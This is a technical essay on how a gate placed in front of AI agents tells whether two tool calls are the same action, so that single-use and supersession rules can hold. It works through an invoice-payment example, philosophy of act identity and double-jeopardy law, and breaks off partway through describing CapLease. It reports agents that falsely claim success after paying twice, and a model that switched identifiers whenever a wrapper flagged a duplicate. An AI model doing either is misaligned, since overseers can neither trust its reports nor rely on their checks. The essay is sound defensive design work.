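# When two AI agent actions count as the same: identity for single-use and supersession rules

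## How a gate enforces single-use and superseded rules

An AI agent is a language model with access to software that lets it act, for example by sending an email, changing a database record or paying a bill. Organisations that give agents this access often add a gate, a component outside the agent that must release an action before it can take effect. Some of a gate's rules concern only the current request, such as a ceiling of $1,000 per payment. Others depend on earlier requests. A single-use rule lets a payment go out only once, and a supersession rule blocks an instruction that someone has since corrected. To apply these two rules, the gate needs a test for whether a new request is the same action as one already on record, even though the wording, reference numbers, parameters or tool may have changed.

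In the running example, an agent has to pay supplier A $500 for invoice 17. Supplier A has also sent invoice 18, which is for different goods but the same amount. The company owes both sums and wants to pay each once.

### Tool calls, gates and sinks

An agent acts by producing a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, write it as the pair c = (tool, args). The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, carries the same pair in a short structured message. The example in its July release post calls `search` with "otters" as its only argument. For invoice 17, the tool might be `send_payment`, with arguments for the payee, amount, currency and invoice number.

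An agent takes several steps to get from a person's request to this call. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe them in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a specification from a security company. The agent interprets the request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, translates the plan into tool calls and ends with a concrete operation that includes an amount and a recipient. Details can shift at each step, so the final call may differ materially from the request, and an approval may cover an earlier version. The gate should therefore check the final call. Wu and colleagues place the check at the last point where a refusal can still prevent an effect, meaning a change the action makes in the world outside the agent. After that point, the call reaches the sink, the system that carries the action out, such as a payment service or a mail server.

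The gate can enforce these rules only if the agent has no other route to the sink. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, requires the same check on every path that can produce the same effect, including shell commands and browser control. Whether a company has closed those paths depends on its installation and can't be determined from a specification. Das has patent applications pending on parts of the design.

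### Why the gate needs stored records

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) contrasts two rules for transfers. The first denies any transfer above 10 credits, which the gate can check by reading the request. The second denies any transfer that would take a team's spending in the last 24 hours above its limit, so the gate needs a running total that changes with every transfer.

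Like the running total, the rule "Pay invoice 17 once" requires the gate to keep a record that survives restarts. Two requests to pay the invoice, an hour apart, can be identical, but the gate should allow the first and refuse the second. It can't tell them apart from their contents alone, so it needs the record. How much a gate built in hardware can store is a separate problem.

The messaging layer will not supply this record. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions, so each request is now independent and can reach any copy of a server. A server that needs continuity can issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. This is convenient for ordinary work but would be a poor basis for a single-use rule, because the history would depend on the agent returning the right handle.

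The gate has to look up an entry and reserve it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two requests can read the record at the same moment and both pass. In Peng and Wu's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each ask to transfer 1. Both checks read 9 and approve the transfer, so the team ends up having spent 11. Two agents working on supplier A's account could likewise both find no entry for invoice 17 and both pay it.

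### One request from proposal to record

Suppose the agent proposes to pay invoice 17. The gate first runs its ordinary permission checks: whether this agent may pay suppliers, whether $500 is within its limit, and whether someone has approved the payment.

Next, the gate converts the call to canonical form, the one agreed representation for all accepted variants of a request. It converts the amounts `500`, `500.00` and `500 USD` to the same value and puts the fields in a fixed order.

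The gate computes an action key from the canonical form and looks it up in its record. Actions with equal keys count as the same action. The key is usually a hash, a short value of fixed length computed from an input of any length. The same input always gives the same hash, and with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Changing a single character gives an unrelated hash, so the gate can use hashes to detect identical inputs but not similar ones.

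Designs differ in what they feed into the hash. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, its payload and a coarse timestamp. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool's definition lists the input fields to include, and the system searches the past 24 hours for duplicates by default.

If the lookup finds the key, the gate refuses the request or returns the stored result. If it finds nothing, the gate records the key as pending and then releases the call. Once the payment service pays and returns a receipt, the gate marks the entry complete. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLease, uses the states issued, prepared and committed for this.

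If the gate had released the payment before writing the record, a crash between the two steps would have left no trace, and the next request for invoice 17 would have gone through. *ZeroGate* (2026) therefore describes a gate that releases an action only after committing the record. After a crash, however, that record shows only that an attempt began, and the gate cannot determine whether money moved. The default in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) is to hold such an action until a human operator decides.

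This is easier when the receiving service cooperates. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "approved" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not. A service can make a non-idempotent operation behave like an idempotent one by accepting an idempotency key, a value that the caller attaches to a request and to every further copy of it. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard place for this value in web requests; a later version (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a working-group draft. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulates a billing service that follows the conventions of the payment company Stripe. In that service, a repeated key with the same parameters returns the original charge, and a repeated key with different parameters produces an error.

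The service compares only keys. Under the tool contract in *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models recover from failed calls, each successful request without a matching key adds a new effect, even if every parameter is identical. CapLease therefore derives the sink's key from the gate's stored entry, so that every further attempt at the same payment carries the same key. Xu and colleagues state that if the sink ignores this key, the gate can still limit how often it admits an action but can no longer guarantee how often the effect occurs.

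### Three rules that look alike

"Single use" can refer to an approval or to an action, and both are easy to confuse with a rule about outdated instructions.

Suppose first that a manager's approval of invoice 17 allows one payment. The system typically turns the approval into a token, which the agent presents at the gate. Many tokens carry a nonce, a value meant for one use, often a long random number. In Das's draft, the permission contains a hash of the action, which ties it to this payment, and a nonce, which ties it to this occasion. The gate can then reject any token it has already received.

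Rejecting old tokens does not enforce the rule, though. Xu and colleagues describe a user who confirms a $500 transfer once. The transfer succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, so the agent asks again and the issuer creates a new token. Each token is used only once, but the single approval has now authorised two transfers. The gate should instead count uses of the authorisation instance, which is the one decision to allow an action a stated number of times, whatever tokens the system later issues for it. An approval for five transfers works the same way, with a limit of five.

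A rule that an action must never happen again is stricter than a limit on the use of approvals. If a second manager who has not heard about the payment also approves invoice 17, her approval is new and unused. The limit on approvals would let the second payment through, but a once-only rule for the invoice would stop it. CapLease keeps one record for each combination of action and confirmation, so a new confirmation allows the action again. That seems right for a transfer the company makes every month but wrong for an invoice.

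Suppose the $500 instruction is still waiting in a queue when supplier A grants a discount, and the manager changes the payment to $450. The old approval is unused and the invoice is unpaid, so neither of the single-use rules blocks the $500 payment. This case needs a supersession rule, under which a later instruction replaces an earlier one for the same slot and the earlier one must not run afterwards. The slot is the matter that successive versions concern, here the payment of invoice 17. The gate has to record which version is current and find that record by something other than the amount, since the amount has changed. Das sets a related requirement, that an older permission must not override a newer revocation, and recommends checking this immediately before the effect as well as when issuing the permission.

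### Missed repeats and false repeats

After a timeout, the gate may receive a second request for invoice 17. The request is a retry if it is meant to complete an action whose outcome is unknown, and a repeat if carrying it out would produce the effect again. The agent often cannot tell which it is sending.

Suppose the agent's first call carries the reference `pay-001`. The bank pays but its reply is lost, so the agent composes the call again, this time with `pay-002`. If the gate hashes the whole call, the two keys differ, the lookup finds nothing, and supplier A receives $1,000 for a $500 invoice. This is a missed repeat, in which the gate treats the same action as new.

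The designer might respond by hashing only the payee and the amount. The new reference then makes no difference, and the gate catches the second payment of invoice 17. But it also refuses invoice 18, which has the same payee and amount. This is a false repeat, where the gate treats a new, legitimate action as one already done.

Removing a field from the key can only make more requests count as the same, and adding one can only make fewer, so either change alone risks reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. Replacing a field can reduce both. A key made from the payee, the amount and the invoice number handles both invoices correctly, provided the tool has a field for the invoice number and the agent fills it in consistently. If the key also includes the agent's identifier, a second agent that takes over the job gets a new key for the same invoice. If the gate searches only the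 last 24 hours, a request repeated two days later counts as new.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, found both errors in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code against simulated applications. In a pilot of 17 episodes with one small model, the model supplied the identifiers itself. In one arm, the wrapper around its calls flagged three times that an identifier already belonged to completed work, and each time the model switched to a new one. A check on recorded runs showed that keys made from the content of the call would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. They would also have matched at least 250 writes that the task required, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to put the same product back. All of those required writes were calls to two shopping-cart functions, so the count is weak evidence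 of how often false repeats would occur with payments.

Missed repeats are usually the more harmful error, since money or messages have already gone out. They are also hard for the agent to notice. In Li's simulated services, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. After a false repeat, someone can normally still do the work, but only if the refusal is visible. If a gate mistakes invoice 18 for a repeat of invoice 17 and returns the stored receipt, the agent could well report invoice 18 as paid.

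### Why agents raise the problem more often than fixed programs

Lost replies are an old problem in networked software, because the caller cannot distinguish a lost request from a lost acknowledgement. A fixed program can save its request and resend it unchanged, with the same identifier, so the gate or sink needs only an exact comparison. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach fails for agents because they write the request afresh when they retry. Even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, rounding differences in the graphics processors can lead to different text. Servers then accept the regenerated request as a new one.

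Agents also have more occasions to repeat a request. After an unclear reply from the bank, an agent may replan and try to pay invoice 17 another way, perhaps with a different tool. It may delegate the supplier's account to a second agent that has not seen the first payment. In a long task, the early part of the conversation, including the evidence of payment, can drop out of the text the model can read. Trofimov and Novikov studied a further problem with agents that write code. If, for example, a block of code fails on its third call after the first two have taken effect, the agent rewrites the whole block and runs it again. Xu and colleagues found equivalent second requests at a rate of about 40% across 10,152 test runs with uncertain outcomes.

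Agents can keep track of identifiers in some conditions. When Li gave every tool an idempotency key and delayed the original request, agents that sent it again reused the original key 432 times and made up a new one twice. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had carried no key. Those agents were continuing the same conversation and could still see their first call. An agent that resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment has no earlier call to copy the key from.

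## What it means for two actions to be the same

Whether two requests count as the same action depends partly on facts, such as whether two account numbers belong to the same supplier. The rule-maker has to decide the rest and write it down. Philosophers and courts have long worked on related questions, and some of their distinctions are useful here.

### Act tokens and act types

An act token is one particular doing by one agent on one occasion. An act type is a kind of doing, which can have any number of tokens. If the company pays supplier A $500 at 10:02 on Monday and again at 11:02, it performs two act tokens of the type "paying supplier A $500". (Act tokens are unrelated to the authorisation tokens that an agent presents at a gate.) The distinction applies to events in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) gives the example of people saying that the sun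 rises every morning. On the usual account, the type recurs and each sunrise is a separate token.

No act token can happen twice, so a ban on repeating a token would forbid nothing. "Never repeat this payment" must therefore forbid another token of some type, and the 10:02 payment belongs to many types. It is a payment to supplier A, a payment of $500, a payment for invoice 17, and a use of `send_payment` with the reference `pay-001`. If the rule covers payments to supplier A, the agent can never pay that supplier again. If it covers uses of `pay-001`, the agent can pay invoice 17 again with the reference `pay-002`. The company wanted the rule to cover payments for invoice 17, but nothing about the 10:02 payment singles out that type, so somebody has to specify it.

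The gate compares a record of one act with a request for another. The requested act will have no token unless the sink carries it out. Calling the request "the same action" therefore means predicting that releasing it would produce another token of a type that the rule allows only once.

### One act with many descriptions, or many acts

Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe held that a single act can have many descriptions. In Davidson's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells it, someone flips a switch, and by doing so turns on the light and alerts a burglar. Davidson held that all three descriptions pick out one bodily movement, which is intentional under the first two and unintentional under the third. Anscombe likewise counts one act when a man, by moving a pump handle, pumps poisoned water to a house and poisons the people inside.

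Jaegwon Kim and Alvin Goldman distinguish actions more finely. Kim treats an event as an object's having a property at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his condition that two events are identical exactly when they have the same object, property and time. Moving a handle and poisoning a household are different properties, so on this view the man at the pump performs several acts at the same moment.

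In *Action and Crime* (1994), Goldman argues for this view from the principle that identical things share all their properties. Suppose Ned's piano playing puts Dolly to sleep and wakes Molly, who is in another room. His playing caused Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not, so these must be two acts. Goldman also argues from the word "by". Ned puts Dolly to sleep by playing the piano, but he doesn't play the piano by putting Dolly to sleep. If there were only one act, the relation should hold in both directions.

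The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that such causal sentences are true and only sound odd. Goldman replies that Moore explains the oddity only for repetitive sentences, and the sentence about Dolly and Molly isn't repetitive. The finer view also has awkward results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to imply that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has done three pumpings. Goldman says of a similar case, a tender kiss on the cheek, that there was one token each of kissing, kissing tenderly and kissing on the cheek. Since there is only one token of kissing, the person kissed only once.

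Both sides would count the payments at 10:02 and 11:02 as two acts, because they happened at different times. They disagree about how many acts happened on one occasion, so settling their dispute would not show whether the second payment is a forbidden repeat. Both views can still help someone writing the rule.

On Davidson and Anscombe's view, a new description of an act is not a new act. The gate's log may list a payment as a `send_payment` call, while the accounts list it as the settlement of invoice 17. A gate that counts these descriptions as separate acts, or looks only for the one it recorded, will get the history wrong.

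The finer view makes it easy to attach a permission to one aspect of an act. In earlier work, Goldman describes a man who owes Smith two dollars and repays him with a two-dollar bill because Smith loves them. The man had a duty to repay Smith, but giving him a two-dollar bill went beyond that duty. Similarly, a manager may have approved paying invoice 17 but not paying it from the company's reserve account. If the agent pays it from that account, Goldman would say that it performed an approved act and an unapproved one, while a follower of Davidson can say that it performed one act, approved under one description and not under another. A rule-maker can use either vocabulary, provided the rule names the description it applies to.

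Goldman also arranges the acts of one occasion in a tree, with a bodily movement at the root and, above it, the acts done by making that movement. For the agent, the tree starts with a message to the payment service. By sending the message it transfers $500, and by transferring $500 it pays invoice 17. *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a set of lecture notes, lists the ways Goldman says one act can generate another, two of which apply here. The message causes money to move, which is causal generation. The transfer counts as paying the invoice because of a contract and accounting rules, which is conventional generation. Moving a chess piece counts as checkmate in the same way, because of the rules of chess.

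Conventional steps depend on circumstances outside the call, so a rule that defines an action by such a step can miss a repeat. Once the company has settled invoice 17, a second transfer of $500 settles nothing, because the company no longer owes anything on it. "Settling invoice 17" is therefore a type with at most one token, and a gate that checked for a second one would never find it. The rule has to cover sending money for invoice 17, whether or not the debt still exists.

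According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Bennett thought that questions about whether two actions are the same were largely about words, and that the answers depend on context and unprincipled intuitions. Experiments by Ulatowski lend this some support. He found that people distinguish between actions differently depending on whether the outcome is morally good or bad, and concluded that no single account seems to fit all cases. A company therefore shouldn't assume that two reviewers who agree to "allow this once" have the same type of action in mind.

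### Sameness as equality of keys

A gate can apply a definition of sameness only if a program can compute it. The gate computes an action key f(a) from each request a. Under the key function f, requests a and b are the same action when f(a) = f(b).

Any sameness defined this way is an equivalence relation, which means it has three properties. Every request is the same as itself, because f(a) = f(a). If a is the same as b, then b is the same as a, because equality works in both directions. Sameness is also transitive, meaning that if a is the same as b and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c, because f(a) = f(b) = f(c).

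An equivalence relation sorts all possible requests into groups that do not overlap. Each group is an act type in the sense above, and a single-use rule allows the gate to release one request from each group. Conversely, a designer can turn any such sorting into a key function by giving each group its own label. Choosing a key function therefore amounts to choosing the types that a rule applies to.

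One key function is finer than another if any two requests it treats as the same are also the same under the other, but not vice versa. For example, the key made from payee, amount and invoice number is finer than the key made from payee and amount. Sometimes neither key is finer, as with a key made from payee and amount and one made from payee and invoice number. Only the first treats equal payments to one payee for invoices 17 and 18 as the same, and only the second treats payments of $500 and $450 to that payee for invoice 17 as the same.

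### Why "similar enough" does not work as a key

A designer may want the gate to treat two payments as the same if their amounts are close, say within $5. Then $500 counts as the same as $505, and $505 counts as the same as $510, but $500 doesn't count as the same as $510. The relation isn't transitive, so no key function can produce it.

If a gate treats requests with close amounts as the same action, its results depend on the order in which the requests arrive. Suppose three payment requests differ only in amount, and the gate refuses any request within $5 of one it has already released. If they arrive as $500, $510 and $505, the gate releases the first two and refuses the third, so the company makes two payments. If $505 arrives first, the gate releases it and refuses the other two, so the company makes only one payment.

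A key can't reproduce the rule that amounts within $5 of each other count as the same. If every two such amounts had equal keys, $500 would have the same key as $505, which would have the same key as $510, and so on, so the key would have to ignore the amount altogether. Rounding to the nearest $10 gives a proper key, but it separates some amounts that are within $5 of each other and matches some that are further apart. With halves rounded up, $504 becomes $500 and $505 becomes $510, so they count as different, while $505 and $514 both become $510 and count as the same.

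Matching requests by time has the same difficulty. *Agent-First Tool API* searches the past 24 hours by default, so in effect it treats matching requests as the same if they are close enough in time. If identical requests arrive at 10:00 on Monday, 09:00 on Tuesday and 08:00 on Wednesday, each is within 24 hours of the next, but the first and last are 46 hours apart. *Verified Tool Calls* includes a coarse timestamp in the hash, which does produce an equivalence relation. But if the timestamp is rounded down to the hour, for example, requests at 10:59 and 11:01 get different keys.

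A cut-off on a score for how similar two texts are in meaning is another "close enough" test, like a cut-off on amounts. A company can still use the score to flag requests for a person to check, but shouldn't rely on it to define what the gate may release once.

### The two conditions on a key

Suppose the rule-maker has decided which requests would really repeat which others. A key function then has to meet two conditions:

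- No missed repeats: if b would repeat a, then f(a) = f(b).
- No false repeats: if f(a) = f(b), then b would repeat a.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. A key can catch every repeat by giving all requests the same value, or avoid every false match by giving each request a different value. To meet both conditions, the key must group requests exactly as the rule-maker does, so no key can meet both if the rule-maker's idea of a repeat is not transitive.

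Xu and colleagues set a similar pair of requirements for action identity in CapLease. Calls with equivalent effects must get the same identity, and calls with security-relevant differences must get different ones. The system rejects ambiguous calls. They tested this on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, across 27 high-risk tools. Tool-specific conversion rules cut the number of equivalent pairs that went undetected from about 45 (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%). No pair with different effects received the same identity. That is a good result on the tested tools, but 324 pairs are too few to rule out a false-repeat rate of around 1%, even if they were a random sample of real traffic.

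The requirements can conflict. Supplier A receives the same $500 whether the agent pays invoice 17 from the reserve account or the current account, so the two calls have equivalent effects for the supplier. But the company may still consider the choice of account security-relevant. Whether the two calls should share an identity depends on what "effect" includes.

### Five levels at which to take a key

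The gate can compute a key from the raw text of a request or from a more abstract description of it. In the table, the gate has already released a `send_payment` call for invoice 17 with amount `500.00` and reference `pay-001`. The agent then sends a second request that would pay the same invoice.

| Level | What the gate compares | A second request it catches | A second request it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
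| Bytes | The exact text of the request | An exact copy | The same fields in another order |
| Parsed call | The tool's name and the value of each argument | The same fields in another order | `500 USD` in place of `500.00` |
| Canonical call | All the arguments, in agreed units and formats | `500 USD` in place of `500.00` | The reference `pay-002`, or another payment tool |
| Effect | The change at the sink | The reference `pay-002`, or another payment tool | A payment of $250 towards the same invoice |
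| Purpose | What the payment is for | A payment of $250 towards the same invoice | A payment whose recorded purpose is wrong |

The ranking is different for invoice 18. Comparing bytes, parsed calls or canonical calls distinguishes its payment from that of invoice 17, as long as the tool has a field for the invoice number. An effect key does so only if the designer counts the invoice number as part of the effect. If the effect is just "supplier A receives $500 from the company", the two payments match and the gate blocks payment of invoice 18. Comparing purposes distinguishes the payments if the first one's purpose is "pay invoice 17", but not if it is "pay supplier A what the company owes".

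The $250 payment shows how an effect key can miss a duplicate payment and can also treat two halves of one payment as duplicates. Suppose the company has already paid the $500, and an agent that can't find the receipt decides to pay in two halves. The gate lets the first $250 through because its effect differs from that of the $500 payment. It then refuses the second $250 as a repeat of the first. A purpose key would have stopped both. But if supplier A had agreed to two instalments from the start, a purpose key that allowed one payment per invoice would block the second instalment, which the company owes.

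Each level up to the canonical call is computed from the one before it and can only merge more requests. This isn't true at the level of effects, because identical requests can have different effects. A call to `pay_latest_invoice` with supplier A as its only argument might pay invoice 17 on Monday and invoice 18 on Tuesday, even though the two requests are the same in every byte. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, note that a function name can come to stand for a different effect after the service behind it changes. To compute an effect key, the gate needs the state of the world as well as the request.

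Similarly, an action's effect doesn't always show its purpose. A plain transfer of $500 to supplier A could be for either invoice, and the transfer itself doesn't show which. The gate has to get the purpose from somewhere else, such as a purchase order or the person who asked for the payment. If it relies on the agent to state the purpose, an agent that has lost track of what it has already paid can also get the purpose wrong.

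Zhu and Wang define effect identity as the change to the outside world, expressed in a standard form that doesn't depend on which tool requested it. In their design, a trusted adapter in front of each sink reduces every request to a fixed set of fields. For a payment, these may include the payer, payee, currency, amount, funding source and expected state of the ledger. The adapter handles only the kinds of request that someone has written rules for, since no program can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Zhu and Wang checked a reference version against 40 fixed test cases, without any live model or service. These cases test whether the mechanism follows its specification, but they don't measure how well such adapters would cover real traffic.

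The list of fields is meant for authorisation, and copying it into a repeat key would be a mistake. The first payment of invoice 17 changes the ledger. If the key included the ledger's expected state, a second payment of the same invoice would get a new key even if nothing else differed, and the system would not recognise it as a repeat.

Davidson once proposed that two events are the same if they have the same causes and the same effects. Critics pointed out that this is circular if causes and effects are themselves events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, and he later gave up the criterion. A rule that two actions are the same if they have the same effect has the same weakness until someone lists the fields that must match for two effects to be the same.

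### Why approvals and bans may need different keys

A gate often has to check both whether a request matches an approval and whether it repeats something already done. The argument against computing one key for both checks has four premises.

The first premise is that an approval covers only what the approver had the chance to review. If the manager saw "$500 to supplier A for invoice 17, from the current account", she has not agreed to a payment from the reserve account. Zhu and Wang describe a subtler case, in which a user authorises one payment through an agent skill, a package of instructions and code that the agent loads. The skill she approved stays the same, but one of its helper programs updates itself, and the new version changes the recipient to one she never reviewed.

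Managers rarely study every field, and many approvals are deliberately broad, such as "pay supplier A's invoices this month, up to $1,000 each". A broad approval doesn't work as a key, so the gate has to test whether the request falls within the stated limits, as it does in Zhu and Wang's design, where each permission sets a ceiling on effects. The limits still have to be as exact as what the approver agreed to. The premise doesn't require comparing bytes, either. No manager cares about the order of the fields, so the gate can safely convert the call to canonical form first.

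The second premise is that a ban on repeats has to cover variants, because the company wants to avoid paying twice, and it loses just as much if the second payment has a new reference or goes through another tool. Some variants are legitimate, though. If the bank returns the $500 because the account has closed, the company needs to pay invoice 17 again, to a new account, and a coarse key would block that payment. A finer key would allow it, but would also allow a second payment to the new account when the original payment had succeeded. It is better to keep the coarse key and reopen the entry for invoice 17 after a confirmed return.

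The third premise is that some details matter to the approver but not to the ban. For example, the manager may care which account the money leaves, but supplier A is overpaid either way. This premise fails for a tool that cancels a subscription and takes only the subscription's number as input. In that case the same details matter to both the approver and the ban, so one key can serve both.

The fourth premise is purely logical. Take two requests, a and b, that differ only in the source account. Protecting the approval requires f(a) and f(b) to differ, but enforcing the ban requires them to be equal, and no function can do both. Joining a coarse key and a fine key into one longer key doesn't help. The joined key behaves like the fine key, because two joined keys are equal only when both parts are equal, so the gate has to look up the two keys separately.

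So where the third premise holds, the gate needs two keys, or one key and a test of limits. Separating them also has a practical benefit, because a slightly wrong key affects the two checks differently. A match with an approval lets a request through, while a match with past actions stops it. If the key is too coarse, the approval check releases payments that nobody reviewed, but the repeat check only refuses some legitimate ones. If the key is too fine, the approval check only sends some requests back to the manager, but the repeat check allows double payments. A cautious designer should therefore lean towards a fine key for approvals and a coarse one for repeats, though the need to let legitimate work through limits how far to go.

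In CapLease, Xu and colleagues identify an action by a fine-grained key consisting of the user, the operation, the complete arguments and the target resource. The gate also checks the executing agent, session and task, but these are listed separately and aren't part of the key. So a second agent that takes over the job cannot get a fresh authorisation from the same confirmation. But a new confirmation still allows the action again, so a company that wants each invoice paid once needs another record with a coarser key, such as the payee and invoice number. Supersession rules need a similar key to identify the slot.

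### How courts decide what counts as the same offence

The law has its own once-only rule, the rule against double jeopardy, which bars the state from trying or punishing a person twice for the same offence. Goldman points out that "offence" here must mean an offence token. Someone who drives drunk in March and again in June has committed the same type of offence twice, and the state can punish each offence.

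Harder cases arise when one episode fits several legal descriptions. In *Blockburger v. United States* (1932), a man had sold morphine to the same buyer on successive days. One of the sales broke two provisions, because the drug was not in its original stamped package and the buyer had no written order. The US Supreme Court applied what is now called the same-elements test, under which one act can amount to two offences if each provision requires proof of a fact that the other does not. Both provisions met that test, so the sale counted as two offences. The Court also treated the two sales as separate offences, although one closely followed the other.

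The same-elements test blocks some double charges. Goldman gives the example of battery and aggravated battery for a single punch. Every element of battery is also an element of aggravated battery, so the two count as the same offence even though aggravated battery requires something more.

The European Court of Human Rights took another approach in *Sergey Zolotukhin v. Russia* (2009). Zolotukhin had already served three days in detention for "minor disorderly acts" when prosecutors charged him with the crime of "disorderly acts" over the same conduct. The court adopted a same-facts test, which bars a second prosecution arising from the same or substantially the same facts, whatever the legal label.

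In a gate, the payment corresponds to the trial, since that is what may happen only once, and the goods that supplier A delivered correspond to the facts. Suppose the company's software has two kinds of payment, an "invoice settlement", which requires an invoice number, and a "supplier advance", which requires a purchase order number. Because each requires something that the other does not, a gate modelled on the same-elements test would treat them as different and could pay for the same goods twice, once under each heading. A gate modelled on the same-facts test would stop the second payment, because both arise from one delivery.

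The same-facts gate makes the opposite error when one delivery creates two real debts. If supplier A charges $500 for the goods and a separate $60 for freight, the gate would refuse the freight payment because both charges arise from the same delivery. The same-elements gate would release it if goods and freight have different requirements. Both gates would release the payment for invoice 18, which is for different goods, much as the Supreme Court treated the second sale of morphine as a new offence.

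Some cases depend on the number of victims. Moore discusses a man who kills two people with one shot. He moved his finger once, but Moore and Goldman agree that he did more wrong than if he had killed one person. Moore accounts for this by making the victim part of the act type, so that "killing Jones" and "killing Long" are different types. Goldman prefers to say that the man committed two tokens of the same offence. Moore's solution is easier to build into a gate. If one call to a batch payment tool pays invoices 17 and 18, the gate can put the invoice number in the key and record two entries for the call. It can then match a later request for invoice 18 alone to the existing entry for that invoice.

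## Single use: telling a retry from a repeat

When the bank's reply to the payment of invoice 17 doesn't arrive, the agent will often ask to pay again. Whether the gate should release the second request depends on whether "once" in the rule means one use of a token, one use of an approval, or one payment of a certain type.

### Counting tokens, approvals or types of payment

Suppose the manager confirms the payment at 10:02. The bank pays but its reply never arrives, and the agent requests the payment again at 10:05. If the issuer, the part of the system that turns approvals into tokens, creates a fresh token for the same confirmation, a gate that only rejects spent tokens will let the second payment through.

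The gate's check works as designed both times. The fault lies with the issuer, which doesn't count how many tokens it has issued for this confirmation. Xu and colleagues call the result semantic replay, which occurs when a system issues, admits or carries out an authorisation more times than the user agreed to. They list seven failures of this kind, and a record of spent tokens prevents only one of them, the reuse of an old token. It doesn't help when two workers pass the same check at the same moment, or when an agent restarts after a crash and pays again because it can't tell whether the first payment went through.

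Better tokens still don't distinguish a retry from a repeat. A protocol called SUDP ties each single-use grant to one exact operation, so nobody can redirect a grant for invoice 17 to another payee. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it refused every second use of a grant but issued a fresh one whenever the agent asked again under the same confirmation. Cryptographic proofs have the same limit. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a proof that a particular agent's request satisfies a policy. The request includes a nonce and a validity time, but the proof can't show whether the payment has already happened, so the paper leaves replay protection to a separate check that keeps records.

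For an invoice, the company can use the stricter rule described earlier and count payments for invoice 17. But that rule needs something like an invoice number to define the type. If the manager tops up a prepaid account with supplier A by $500, no number separates this top-up from the next one, and a rule allowing only one top-up would block all later ones. For payments like these, the gate has to count uses of the approval.

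### Why checking with the bank is not enough

The agent could instead check the bank's list of payments before trying again. If the payment is listed, a second one would be a repeat, and if it isn't, the agent can safely retry. This works well when the first request has either taken effect or disappeared. In Li's simulated services, six frontier models nearly always checked after a timeout. When the action had gone through and only the acknowledgement was missing, they duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for two weaker models.

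The check fails when the first request is still on its way. Li simulated this with requests that timed out but took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent them. An agent could check, find nothing and resend the request, and then both would go through. The same frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes. Across all the late-request episodes, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them produced duplicates. Nearly all had waited as long as the documentation said new entries take to appear, but they counted from the error, before the original request had taken effect.

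Li also proves that no policy of checking can solve this for a service without idempotency keys. After a timeout, the request may have vanished, or it may take effect after a delay δ. Until that effect becomes visible, the agent sees the same replies and lists in both cases, so it must behave the same way. If the request has vanished, the agent can pay the invoice only by sending the request again, so any policy that always gets the invoice paid will do so within some time T. If δ is longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a new payment takes to show up on the list, the agent will also send the request again when the original is only delayed, and the invoice will be paid twice.

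The only exception to the proof is knowing the longest possible delay and waiting until it has passed. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. When Li instead drew delays from a range of 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour succeeded in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. Idempotency keys, with a wrapper to attach them, succeeded in 94% and took a minute and a half. Li chose the range, so the 84% is weak evidence about any real bank. Still, a company can't know how long to wait unless it knows its bank's longest delay.

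The gate therefore can't always find out whether another request would pay supplier A again. But it can attach the request to the attempt already on record and send it with the same key, so that the bank carries out at most one of them. CapLease, the system by Xu and colleagues, is built around this idea.

### How CapLease counts the uses of an approval

CapLease runs after an ordinary permission check decides whether the agent may make the payment. It uses four pieces of information that less careful designs tend to mix together.

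The first is the action identity, σ = (Pᵤ, h_c, h_a, R). Pᵤ is the user on whose behalf the agent acts, h_c is a hash of the operation, h_a is a hash of its complete arguments, and R is the target resource. For invoice 17, the user would be the manager, the operation the transfer, the arguments "supplier A, $500, invoice 17", and the resource the account.

The execution context, χ = (Pₑ, S, T, vₚ, vₛ), records the agent that carries out the action, the session, the task, and the current versions of the policy and the tool's description. The context limits who may use the approval and where, but it isn't part of the action identity. If the agent or session changes, the context of the existing record must be updated or narrowed, or the user must confirm again.

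The third piece is the confirmation event, eᵤ, which stands for one decision by an authenticated user about the action on the screen. The last is the budget, b, the number of times the user allows the action. The authorisation instance is the combination α = (σ, eᵤ, b). A payment then goes through four steps:

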